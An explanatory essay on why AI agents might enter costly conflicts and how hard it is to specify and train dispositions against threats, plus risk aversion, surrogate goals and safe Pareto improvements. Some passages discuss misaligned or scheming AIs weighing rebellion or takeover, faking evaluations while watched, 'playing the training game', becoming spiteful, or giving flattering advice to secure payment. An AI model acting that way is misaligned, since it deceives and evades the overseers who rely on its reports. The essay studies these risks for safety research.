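# How hard different conflict-reducing dispositions are to specify and train in AI systems

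## Costly conflict between AI agents and five dispositions meant to reduce it

AI agents are software systems that pursue goals by taking actions over many steps. They usually act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. When agents with different principals want the same money, computing power or territory, they may have to bargain over it. Bargaining sometimes fails in a way that hurts everyone involved, as when one side carries out a threat or both sides fight over something they could have divided.

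Researchers have proposed several dispositions that would make costly conflict between AI agents rarer or less destructive. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, whatever the agent's other goals. Five recur in the proposals: not making threats, not carrying them out, delaying binding commitments, accepting safe Pareto improvements, and adopting surrogate goals. A developer could state some of these in a sentence, while others need careful definitions before anyone can tell whether an agent has complied. How hard a disposition is to specify and train is a separate question from whether it would be wise for an agent to have it.

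### Why capable agents may fight

The theory comes from the study of war between states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, observed that war is always inefficient after the fact, as long as fighting does some harm to both sides. Both would have done better to accept the same final result without fighting, even if one of them expected to come out ahead.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and war would leave each side 10 worse off, whoever wins. The stronger state expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and the weaker expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the stronger state more than 50 and less than 70 is therefore better for both than war. Fearon concludes that an explanation of war has to identify what kept the two sides from settling. It is not enough to say that no higher authority stops states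 from fighting, or that a state expected to gain from the war.

Fearon found two mechanisms convincing. One is private information. Each side knows more than its opponent about its own strength and resolve (its willingness to fight), and each has a reason to exaggerate both, because a party that looks ready to fight gets a better deal. Neither can therefore take the other's word, and one may push too hard against an opponent that really will fight. The other is the inability to commit. A country about to grow much stronger might gladly promise not to exploit its new position, but if nothing will hold it to the promise later, its neighbour may prefer to attack now. Fearon found disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, less persuasive as a cause, since the parties can usually make side payments or take turns.

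Clifton (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applied this analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. He defines costly conflict as an outcome that all the agents involved like less than some other available outcome. His list of causes assumes agents that maximise expected utility, so it covers how conflict could arise between such agents, but not how often it would. The list includes Fearon's two mechanisms but gives much more space to another, incompatible commitments.

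A demand is what a party insists on getting before it will settle. A binding commitment is a step that makes a later choice impossible or very hard to reverse. An AI might bind itself by giving a successor system fixed instructions or by changing its own values. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, and each needs some time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's move, so their demands add up to 120 per cent. This can happen even if both AIs judge each other's strength correctly.

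DiGiovanni doubts that escape clauses, in which each AI promises to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one, are enough to solve this problem. Each AI may leave the clause out because it expects a counterpart that sees the clause to exploit it by demanding more.

Very capable AIs might be far better than states at proving what they intend, but that might not be enough to solve these problems. An AI could let its counterpart inspect copies of it, or the two could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. An agent with a weakness to hide could let its copies and the other side's copies examine one another and report only what the bargain requires. Clifton gives three reasons why these methods might not work. Designing a more transparent successor could take more time than an AI in a close race thinks it can spare. AIs might become able to start a destructive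 conflict before they are able to inspect or redesign AIs. And the facts that determine how willing a large, complex system is to fight may be too complicated to disclose in a form others can check.

Conflict between AIs and humans may be even harder to settle. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining model to it and argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms are especially likely to operate. AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and humans and AIs analyse information differently.

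Better disclosure doesn't help agents that must choose their commitments before they know what the others have chosen. Greater credibility could even increase total losses because, as Clifton points out, agents may commit to carrying out threats more often when everyone believes their commitments. Spite adds to the danger too. A spiteful agent counts part of the other side's loss as its own gain, so conflict seems less bad to it and it prefers fewer settlements to fighting. Training could produce such agents by accident if developers select the ones that do best relative to their opponents, because harming an opponent then improves an agent's score.

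### A threat over an asset worth 10

An agent makes a threat when it announces that it will harm a target unless the target complies, and it would otherwise have no interest in doing that harm. It executes the threat if it does the announced harm after the target refuses.

Suppose a target holds an asset worth 10 to either side. A threatener announces that it will inflict a harm of 20 on the target, at a loss of 2 to itself, unless it receives the asset. The target concedes half the time, and the threatener always carries out the threat when the target refuses. The payoffs below are gains and losses relative to the case where nobody makes a threat and the target keeps its asset.

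| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target concedes | +10 | −10 |
| Threat, refusal and execution | −2 | −20 |
| Average over both responses to the threat | +4 | −15 |

The threatener's average is half of 10 minus half of 2, or 5 − 1 = 4. The target's is half of −10 plus half of −20, or −5 − 10 = −15. The threatener therefore gains on average by making the threat, although the two sides together lose 11. All of that loss comes from the refusals, since a concession only moves the asset from one owner to the other. Carrying out the threat is costly conflict in Clifton's sense because both sides would have preferred either no threat or a concession.

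The target loses 10 if it concedes and 20 if it refuses and the threat is executed, but it may still refuse for either of two reasons. It may have misjudged the threatener's resolve, because a target that puts the chance of execution below one half expects to lose less than 10 by refusing. Or it may have committed in advance never to concede, hoping to discourage threats, and then met a threatener that had already committed to executing its threat.

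Once the target has refused, doing the harm lowers the threatener's payoff by 2 and gains it nothing in this dispute. The threatener will go ahead only if it has committed itself beforehand or expects some later benefit, such as a reputation that makes the next target concede. Making the threat can be worthwhile even if the target will probably refuse. If the target concedes with probability *q*, the threatener's expected payoff is 10*q* − 2(1 − *q*), which is positive whenever *q* is greater than one in six.

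The fixed concession rate is a simplification, because a target that knew more about the threatener's dispositions would change how often it gave in, and a threatener that expected this would change what it threatened. The averages of +4 and −15 are a baseline for measuring such changes.

### Where each disposition acts

The disposition not to make threats takes effect earliest. An agent with this disposition does not threaten to harm the target to get the asset, so both sides' payoffs stay at 0. The agent gives up the payoff of 4 it could have expected from making the threat.

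An agent disposed not to carry out threats may still make one, and the disposition takes effect only if the target refuses. The agent then walks away, which saves it 2 and the target 20. A target that believes the threat may still hand over the asset.

The disposition to delay binding commitments applies before any agent has made one. The agent puts off irreversible steps, such as rewriting its own values or fixing a successor's instructions, while it can still learn what others have done or find a safer way to bargain. Either side of a threat can have this disposition, which leaves a threatener free to back down instead of carrying out the threat and a target free to settle instead of refusing.

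A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni's proposed SPIs keep each party's demands the same and change what happens when bargaining fails. In one, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they reach no deal, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the asset example, the threatener would demand as much as before and the target would refuse as often, but failed bargaining would lead to something less destructive than the harm of 20.

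Surrogate goals are a special case of SPIs in which the target adopts an extra goal before a threat arrives. Thwarting this goal does not harm the target's principal, but the target responds to threats against it as it would to threats against what the principal really values. Clifton's example is an AI that treats a threat to simulate clouds like a threat against its overseer's deepest values. The benefit comes when bargaining fails, because a threatener that has aimed at the surrogate goal then loses its 2 carrying out a threat that does not harm the principal.

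### Where the proposals come from

Much of this work comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs. According to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which suggested giving an agent a "meaningless" goal as a honeypot for threats, so that an escalating threat would no longer lead to great harm. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed the broader and more formal idea of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently arrived at something close to surrogate goals. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden recommended experiments with surrogate goals in language models. *Implementing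 surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes ways to give models such goals, the simplest being a prompt that explains the idea and asks the model to adopt the goal.

Finnveden also gives an argument for shaping an AI's dispositions even if its wider values come out wrong. Developers may fail to build AI that shares their aims, and may also lose control of it. For a period, AIs could then have a credible chance of taking over while humanity could still fight back, and a settlement would leave both sides better off than a war. The dispositions of those AIs would matter greatly to the people dealing with them and to any other AIs of similar power.

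Influencing these dispositions might also be feasible when full alignment is not. Finnveden thinks that even if corrigibility, a willingness to accept human correction, turns out to be an unnatural property that training seldom produces, the absence of spite need not be equally hard to get. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* makes a similar case for risk aversion, arguing that it is a broad target and easy to reward accurately, and that in many circumstances humans could pay a risk-averse AI not to rebel.

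The argument applies better to some of the five dispositions than to others. Finnveden includes an absence of spite and diminishing returns to resources among the traits that might be worth instilling in a misaligned AI, but lists surrogate goals separately, among projects on cooperation. A surrogate goal requires much more of an agent than an absence of spite does, because the agent must recognise which threats the goal covers and respond to them in a particular way.

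The dispositions also differ in how much they work against an AI's other goals. Refusing to make threats lowers the threatener's expected payoff in the example by 4, so an AI with the wrong values would have some reason to drop this disposition once it could. An SPI should leave every party at least as well off as before, so DiGiovanni sees no clear incentive for a misaligned AI to sabotage research on SPIs.

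If SPIs are good for everyone, capable AIs will presumably find and use them without help. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably will, but he worries that before then, less careful AIs or the humans overseeing them might hastily make crude commitments that rule SPIs out, or weaken the other parties' reasons to agree to one.

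## What makes a disposition easy or hard to specify and train

To train a disposition into an AI, a developer has to describe the wanted behaviour, put the AI in situations that call for it, and reward the AI when it behaves that way. The reward comes from a grader (a human, a program or another model) that scores one episode at a time. An episode is a complete run through a task or conversation. A disposition can be easy to handle at one step and very hard at another, so it helps to consider the difficulty of each step separately.

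### Five meanings of "easy"

Five questions cover most of what people mean when they call a disposition easy or hard:

1. Can the developer write the behaviour down precisely enough to settle whether a given act complies?
2. Can a grader label an episode correctly?
3. What does the agent have to know about the world and about other agents?
4. What value judgments does the agent have to make?
5. Can training supply enough of the situations in which the disposition matters?

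A rule such as "Follow the user's instructions" can be easy to state even when compliance with it is hard to grade. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that when an AI writes millions of lines of code, it will be hard to tell whether it did what the user asked, and so hard to reward it accurately.

Other behaviour is hard to explain, but a grader can easily measure it from a model's choices. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value several language models would give up to avoid a gamble. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5 per cent at the lowest stakes and roughly 15 per cent at $10 million. Over the same range, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 10 to 24 per cent, and GPT 5.6 Sol from nothing to about 8. The models may be copying human habits in their training data, or alignment training may have made them more cautious when more is at stake,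 but the paper does not identify the cause.

An agent can also fail at a simple rule because it doesn't know enough to apply it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and a refusal scores 0. Answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80 per cent. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested language models on such choices. In pure gambles, where the models were given the odds, they refused nearly every bet with a negative expected reward. They did badly under the same rule when they also had to answer a question and estimate how likely they were to be right.

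A disposition can require value judgments as well as forecasts. In the territory example, the cost of 10 that war imposed on each state already includes a judgment about how much territory a given number of deaths is worth. An agent instructed to accept any settlement its principal would prefer to war might forecast the deaths perfectly and still get this judgment wrong. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) suggested that an AI trying to do what its overseers wanted could still start a war they would not endorse, for example through a misunderstanding about how bad the conflict would be. They doubt that consulting the overseers first would always prevent this.

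Finally, a developer may have a clear rule and a reliable grader but no way to create the situations that matter. A developer can offer an AI the choice between a sure $4 and an even chance of $10 any number of times, but can't safely offer it a real opportunity to take over the world. Finnveden's project list for Forethought describes the same difficulty for any disposition that has to hold once humans no longer fully control their AI systems, since developers can't easily present situations from that future today.

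### Coarse and fine changes to a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI has goals that its developers did not intend. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni acknowledge that it seems difficult to steer such an AI's behaviour in conflicts in any particular direction. They still think that some attempts are more likely to work than others. A coarse change makes the AI less inclined to seek conflict in general, for example by keeping it from becoming spiteful. A fine change affects how the AI approaches bargaining problems, for example by making it reason more cautiously about commitments. They expect coarse changes to be the more effective of the two, and argue as follows:

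1. At some point in training, an AI may begin "playing the training game", which means that it behaves well because it has worked out how to score well. If it already has a misaligned goal by then, developers need to influence its goals earlier.
2. Many different goals are compatible with good performance early in training, so developers can't predict in detail which one the AI will acquire.
3. They may still be able to predict whether training favours conflict. If it selects agents that act as though they wanted a high reward for themselves and a low one for their counterpart, an agent will tend to pursue something correlated with its own reward and to obstruct something correlated with the counterpart's.
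4. Developers can remove this pressure by changing how they give rewards, without knowing what the AI will end up pursuing.

The main example adapts a thought experiment about SmartVault, an imaginary vault run by an AI. A part of the system called the reporter answers human overseers' questions about what is happening inside the vault. The overseers want a reporter that answers truthfully, but training may produce one that gives the answers humans approve of, whether or not they are true.

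Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni imagine two SmartVault reporters training in a shared environment, where the overseers repeatedly keep whichever reporter gets the higher reward. This can make the reporters spiteful. The overseers can remove the reporters' incentive to harm each other by no longer rewarding them competitively, even if the overseers still can't tell whether either reporter is truthful.

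Human evolution is a second example. An observer might not have been able to predict exactly what people would come to care about instead of reproductive success, but could still have foreseen, from the way evolution rewarded cooperation and competition, that people would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

These examples describe how a coarse change could work, but give no separate reason to think that a fine change would fail. One possible reason is that caution about commitments depends on how an AI thinks about them and what it expects other agents to do. Developers can tell from a reward scheme alone whether it is competitive, but not whether an AI will reason carefully about an unfamiliar bargain.

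The SmartVault remedy also removes a pressure instead of adding a disposition. Developers could similarly avoid rewarding agents that succeed by making threats. Removing an incentive would not give an AI a surrogate goal, however, because the AI has to acquire that goal. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest rewarding prosocial behaviour and punishing antisocial behaviour early in training. They think this takes little enough effort to be worth trying, and hope it will influence the AI's goals before it starts playing the training game.

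Simplicity can also work against the developer. An AI that learns to harm one particular opponent is less dangerous than one that learns to harm any counterpart. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think the more general tendency may be more likely if the AI trains in several competitive environments, because working out what a counterpart wants and obstructing it is a simpler policy than storing a separate target for each environment.

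### Common properties and narrow targets

In his project list for Forethought, Finnveden thinks that a lack of spite, or some desire for humans to do well by their own standards, could plausibly be common under some training schemes. But he thinks human values are so complex that no developer would get them without a highly targeted search or design.

One of his backup plans is to train several models under somewhat different conditions, evaluate them all and deploy the best. Its chance of success depends on how common the wanted property is among trained models. Suppose one training run in five produces a model without spite. If the runs are independent, ten of them have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one such model. If only one run in a million produces the wanted property, the chance is about one in 100,000. Real runs would have much in common, so extra runs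 would help less than this calculation implies.

The developer would also have to recognise the right model. Finnveden warns that the plan would always have a large chance of failing, partly because models might know what the evaluation was meant to detect and fake it.

Finnveden gives another reason to prefer properties that appear without much searching. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, adjusts a model until it behaves as wanted on the cases the developer can present, but this may be a shallow fix that applies only to those cases. He thinks a property that appears after a change to the model's architecture or original training data is somewhat more likely to reflect a deeper difference. Two models that pass the same test could therefore deserve different amounts of trust, depending on how they came to pass it.

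His examples of common properties are informed guesses, and he proposes experiments that could check them. Researchers could compare models trained only on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, with models also trained on games with room for cooperation. They could also give models explicit payoffs in difficult dilemmas and look for cases where being "nice" and being "cooperative" require different actions. If the two traits always changed together, a developer might have to influence both at once.

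### Risk aversion as a comparison

A detailed case for the ease of training one particular disposition comes from the 2026 Forethought report on risk aversion, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. They want AIs to treat each extra dollar as worth less than the one before. The version they recommend is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which has the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

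where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets the strength of the aversion. With α = 0.01, an AI would give up an even chance of $100 or nothing for a sure $39, but not for a sure $37.

With the same function, a small promised payment can outweigh a chance at enormous wealth. Suppose an AI believes that rebelling has a 50 per cent chance of winning it almost unlimited wealth and a 50 per cent chance of leaving it with nothing. If it cooperates, it believes there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay it the x dollars they promised. Utility never exceeds 1, so rebellion is worth about 0.50. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which is greater than 0.50 once x is above 100 × ln 51, or roughly $393. A risk-neutral AI would need a promise of about 98 per cent of what it could win by rebelling before it preferred to cooperate.

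Forethought calls risk aversion "a broad target and easy to reward accurately". The part about rewards is strongest for gambles with stated odds. The grader calculates the expected utility of each option and rewards the AI for choosing the best one. With CARA, the grader doesn't need to know how much money the AI already has or expects to get later. If X is what an option pays and B is wealth that doesn't depend on the choice, then

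E[e^(−α(X + B))] = E[e^(−αX)] × E[e^(−αB)]

The last factor is the same for every option, so it can't change which one is best. Only CARA and risk-neutral agents have this property.

The target is broad. The AI could ultimately want paperclips or anything else, as long as it wants them in a way that makes it risk-averse in resources. The strength of this aversion, α, can also vary a great deal. If α were 10,000 times smaller, humans would have to offer $3.94 million instead of $394, which Forethought thinks could still be economical for a powerful AI. But an AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with near certainty than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

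The five questions have very different answers for the small gambles used in training than for the takeover decision the training is meant to influence.

| Question | Small gamble with stated odds | Real chance to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the behaviour down | One formula | The same formula |
| Grading | Calculate which option is best | Developers can't safely run episodes to grade |
| Knowledge | The odds and prizes in the offer | The AI's chance of success and the chance that humans will pay |
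| Value judgments | The formula settles how to trade money against risk | The AI must also weigh money against other things it cares about |
| Training situations | As many as the developer wants | None that the developer can safely create |

Commenters on Forethought's report focused on cases beyond the small gambles. One found it implausible that risk aversion would carry over as hoped in an egregiously misaligned AI, and worried that a scheming AI (one that hides its real goals during training) might become too cautious even to accept deals. Thornley replied that he wasn't confident either, and claimed only that the chances of success were high enough to justify trying.

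Alex Mallen objected that strong risk aversion conflicts with motives developers might want, because an AI with an important role in running a company worth trillions of dollars could not be very risk-averse in its decisions. Thornley answers that the aversion should cover only the AI's own resources. Similarly, hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, but their employers arrange their pay so that they take more risk with the fund's money. This is reasonable, but it makes the specification longer, because the AI has to distinguish its own resources from those it manages.

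The effect of risk aversion can also depend on how humans pay the AI. In an objection posted in the comments on Forethought's report, Steven Byrnes imagines a risk-averse AI that advises humans on how to make a more powerful AI safe. If it gets paid only when humans accept its plan, it may prefer flattering advice that they will certainly accept to honest advice that they may reject. Thornley replied that humans should pay the AI for doing the work whether or not they accept the plan, and add a bonus once they can judge its quality. Honest advice is then the better choice for the AI. The AI is equally risk-averse under both payment schemes, so a grader that measured only its attitude to risk would miss the difference.

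Elliot Callender objected that every step of an AI's reasoning involves uncertainty and that an AI may divide up the world very differently from humans, so developers can't assume it will apply risk aversion where they intended. Another commenter answered that only the AI's own probabilities matter, because it uses them to compare cooperation with rebellion. That explains which probabilities to use, but it doesn't show that an AI trained on small gambles will apply risk aversion when it considers rebelling.

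### Simple to state and simple to learn

Forethought is optimistic partly because the CARA formula is short. Neural networks are biased towards solutions that are simple by various formal measures, so a simple preference may be easier to instil and more likely to hold in unfamiliar situations. Thornley and MacAskill admit that it is hard to predict whether a risk-averse AI or a scheming one would be simpler by those measures. They rely instead on an intuitive sense of simplicity, by which a risk-averse AI is only slightly more complex. But a preference that seems simple to a person reading its formula may not be simple for a network to represent.

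Some evidence suggests that models can learn risk aversion quickly. Forethought cites an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made risk-averse choices between gambles and described itself as risk-averse after just one training pass through 32 examples.

Training models to be reliably risk-averse has proved harder. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles, then tested it at astronomical stakes. With the best methods, it chose the safe, cooperative option around 70 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent. In a separate experiment, they trained a reward model, which scores other models' answers. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6 per cent of pairs. The two figures measure different tasks, but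 they suggest that a nearly perfect reward model doesn't guarantee nearly perfect behaviour in an agent.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, compared stating a trait with training it more directly. They wrote twelve "constitutions", short lists of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They put each constitution in a model's prompt, then trained a second copy of the model to answer as the prompted copy would without seeing the constitution.

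How easy a disposition is to learn depends on the model as well as the written description. All four models in the experiment followed the constitution readily when it was in the prompt. After training, the two models from Google's Gemma family roughly matched their prompted copies on the main test, but the two from Alibaba's Qwen family improved much less on average. The Qwen family could still learn the trait, since its best versions did very well when the researchers presented the decisions in other formats.

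A more detailed description didn't reliably help. Adding worked examples usually made the models choose the wanted option less often, and tracing out the utility curve had mixed effects. All four models responded better to a description of what kind of agent they were than to procedures for particular situations. The Gemma models needed more than about two million tokens (units of text a model processes) before they improved much. These results are evidence against using the length or precision of a specification to judge how easily a disposition can be learned, since a more exact text sometimes produced less of the behaviour.

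A disposition that is simple to state may still be hard to train, partly because training examples usually fit more than one rule. An AI that always took the safe option would make the same choice as a CARA agent on many gambles, and "avoid gambles" is an even simpler rule. Dhoot and colleagues found something close to this in the larger Gemma model, which answered without calculating and was too cautious on every item near the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent. Training also increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards, although it wasn't meant to.

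Frontier models' existing attitudes to risk show that a behaviour can resemble the target and still be far from it. Even the most cautious model in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* gave up only about 24 per cent of the expected value at $10 million, whereas a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would take a sure $70 over an even chance of $20 million or nothing. Both are "risk-averse" in the ordinary sense, but only the CARA agent could be paid a few hundred dollars not to rebel.

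A short statement can also depend on concepts that are hard to apply. The CARA formula needs only the odds and prizes. "Do not make threats" is shorter, but an AI can't learn it correctly without learning to judge whether an agent would have had an interest in doing the harm anyway. Several of the five dispositions require judgments about what other agents want or would do, so risk aversion over stated gambles is an easier case than they are.

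One commenter on Forethought's report raised a more basic objection, that developers have no idea how to give a superintelligent AI any chosen set of preferences. If they learned how to make it risk-averse, they would presumably also know how to stop it from wanting paperclips. On this view, choosing a simpler preference helps little because the difficulty lies in instilling any preference at all. The commenter did think it somewhat plausible that training for risk aversion would generalize better than other training. Thornley is more optimistic about AIs that are not yet superintelligent and hopes they could help align their successors.

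Faking may be the most serious problem. An AI that understands a simple rule can get full marks from the grader by following it whenever it thinks a developer is watching. Thornley hopes to avoid this by instilling risk aversion before the AI understands its situation well enough to scheme. That might work for a preference about money, which an AI can acquire while knowing very little about the people training it. It is less promising for a disposition that requires understanding other agents' intentions, because an AI with that understanding may already know enough to deceive its developers.

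## Not making threats

An agent with this disposition never says it will harm someone when its only reason to do so would be to make them comply. Saying so breaks the rule even if the agent is bluffing or the target doesn't give in. Philosophers have written more about coercion, a narrower concept than threats. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* explains that, on Robert Nozick's account, one person coerces another only if the other complies.

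*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a clear example of a threat. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Her only reason to press it is to put pressure on Bob. Many announcements in ordinary bargaining are harder to classify, because the speaker may have other reasons for doing what it says it will do.

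### The same words as a threat and as a warning

In the asset example, this disposition keeps both payoffs at 0. A threatener has to estimate the chance that the target will concede before it can tell whether a threat is worth making. An agent that never makes threats doesn't need this estimate, so it can ignore the target's resolve, beliefs and prior commitments and only has to know that the act would hurt the target.

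But the agent does need to know something about itself. Suppose the harmful act would earn the agent 3 instead of costing it 2. For example, the agent might have work to run on a shared server, and running it will crash the target's system. The agent plans to go ahead unless someone gives it a reason not to. Each cell in the table below gives the agent's payoff, then the target's.

| Value of the harmful act to the agent | Agent says nothing | Agent announces the harm, target concedes | Agent announces the harm, target refuses |
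|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0, 0 | +10, −10 | −2, −20 |
| +3 | +3, −20 | +10, −10 | +3, −20 |

In the first row, the announcement is a threat, and the target would have been better off if the agent had kept quiet. In the second row, the agent would have done the harm anyway, so its announcement is a warning combined with an offer to hold back in return for the asset. If the target accepts, the agent gets 10 instead of 3 and the target loses 10 instead of 20. A rule that banned the announcement would make both worse off.

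The agent could use the same words in both cases, so a grader has to know what the harmful act is worth to the agent to label the announcement correctly. An agent in the first row has a reason to pretend to be in the second.

### Rival baselines

Philosophers face the same problem when they try to tell threats from offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions compare the person's situation with another one, which Nozick called the baseline. According to Scott Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work since Nozick's 1969 essay has explained coercion by how the victim's situation changes, typically relative to such a baseline.

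The definition of a threat used for AI agents also depends on the speaker. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Alice announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. This is a threat if the advertisements would bring her no customers, because she would then have no reason to run them except to influence Bob. If they would bring her $150 in new business, she is telling Bob about something she already had reason to do. The baseline is what the speaker would want to do if it couldn't influence the target.

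Nozick's baseline was the normal and expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of the target's action worse than they would have been in that course of events. But "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. Suppose an agent floods a rival's servers with junk traffic every night and then proposes to stop for a fee. The proposal is an offer if "expected" means predicted, since the rival predicts another flood tonight, but a threat if it means morally required, since the rival has a right not to be flooded.

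*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies how language-model agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another. Its list of coercive techniques includes "conditional withdrawal", in which an agent offers to undo harm it has already done if the other agent complies. The paper defines this technique but leaves it out of its scoring.

Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is often an unstable standard. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. This makes his customers worse off than before, yet he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed comparing the proposal with the situation without the speaker's own contribution. Without the merchant, the customers couldn't buy from him at any price, so the higher price still counts as an offer.

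Frankfurt's test gives a strange result when the speaker has a duty to help. A commenter in the online discussion *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* imagines someone who sees a child drowning in a pond and will pull him out only for $1,000. The child would drown without this person, so the demand is an offer by Frankfurt's test, but it seems like blackmail to the commenter. The discussion suggests that the right baseline is rescuing the child, because the person should do that anyway.

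This kind of baseline is called moralised because it depends on what people owe one another. Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion is the best-known defence of one. Moralised baselines agree better with ordinary judgments about lawsuits and rescues, but people disagree about what they owe one another. The same commenter points out that when firefighters strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. A moralised definition can also settle a dispute in advance. Someone who already believes that free markets respect everyone's rights will conclude that no market exchange is coercive, however desperate one party was.

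Only the moralised baseline requires a grader to judge right and wrong. The other baselines require factual judgements, though about situations that never happened.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue. A developer who wants to prevent harmful conflict has good reason to look at the speaker's interests. If the speaker has no other reason to do the harm, carrying out the threat leaves both sides worse off than if the speaker had never made it.

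### Seven hard cases

The table below applies four baselines to seven kinds of announcement or act. "Prediction" is Nozick's expected course of events without its moral part, "subtraction" is Frankfurt's test, and "entitlement" is a moralised baseline.

| Case | Speaker's other interests | Prediction | Subtraction | Entitlement | Can a grader label it from the transcript? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
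| Blackmail with true information | Threat, unless the speaker would publish anyway | Threat, if exposure was unlikely | Threat | Disputed | Usually, but a speaker with another reason to publish looks the same |
| Strike notice | Threat | Threat, if work would have continued | Not a threat | Not a threat, if the workers have a right to strike | Yes, once the developer has chosen a baseline |
| Warning of legal action | Not a threat, if suing is worth the cost | Not a threat, if such claims usually go to court | Threat | Not a threat, if the claim is valid | No |
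| Walking away from a deal | Not a threat, if the speaker has a better option | Depends on whether a deal was likely | Not a threat | Not a threat, unless the speaker owes the target a deal | Yes by subtraction, no by interests |
| Penalty clause | Not a threat, if the speaker gains from collecting | Not a threat once both have signed | An offer before signing, a threat afterwards | Not a threat, if both agreed freely | Usually, if the transcript includes the contract |
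| Moving assets without comment | Threat, if the move has no other purpose | Threat, if the move is unusual | Threat, if the move signals harm | Depends on the right to make the move | No |
| Threat through a subagent | Threat by the first agent's interests, perhaps not by the subagent's | Same as a direct threat | Same as a direct threat | Same as a direct threat | Only with both agents' records |

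Blackmail with true information has long puzzled philosophers and lawyers, because publishing a true story is usually legal and so is asking for money. Under a moralised baseline, whether it counts as a threat depends on whether the speaker's right to publish or the target's privacy comes first. Looking at the speaker's interests helps, since a blackmailer with photographs of an affair may gain nothing by publishing them, while a newspaper would earn money from the story. But a photographer might wait outside hotels to catch couples he can charge for silence, and once he has the pictures, he could also sell them to a newspaper, which gives him another reason to publish. A rule based on interests therefore has to depend on what he wanted before he set out to get a hold over anyone, which a grader can't tell from his message to the couple alone.

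Strikes and hard bargaining cause a different problem for the same baseline. Workers lose pay when they strike, and most would have no reason to stop working except to get better terms, so a strike notice is a threat by the standard of the speaker's interests. Ordinary toughness in negotiation also counts as a threat by this standard. Suppose one agent proposes how to divide 100, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. If the second agent announces that it will reject anything below 40, it is saying that it would give up an offer of 20 purely to penalise the first. Few developers would want to forbid an agent from making such an announcement.

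Frankfurt's test handles both cases, because the strikers and the second agent are only withholding something. An employer without these workers, or a proposer with nobody to accept its proposal, would be in much the same position as after the refusal. A developer could therefore combine two tests and count an announcement as a threat only if

1. the act would leave the target worse off than if the speaker had not been involved at all, and
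2. the speaker would have no interest in the act apart from its effect on the target's choice.

The combined rule forbids Alice's button, the useless advertisements and typical blackmail. It allows strikes, refusals to deal and warnings about things the speaker had reason to do anyway. It also allows the demand for $1,000 beside the pond, and correcting that would require a judgment about duties.

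A grader may need a lot of information to judge a legal warning. Suppose a creditor has a valid claim to $100 and a lawsuit would cost $30. If the debtor won't pay, the creditor gains $70 by suing. A creditor with a $10 claim and the same costs would lose $20 in court, so suing makes sense only as a way to frighten the debtor into settling. Both creditors could send the same letter. To tell them apart, the grader would need to know the strength of the claim and the cost of pursuing it, which the correspondence may not include.

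A penalty clause is easier to classify because the parties have written it down and agreed to it. A buyer who charges 5 per cent for late delivery gains money by enforcing the clause. The clause could count as a threat if it instead made both sides destroy a deposit after a delay, since enforcing it would then benefit nobody. In either case, a grader could work out who gains by reading the terms.

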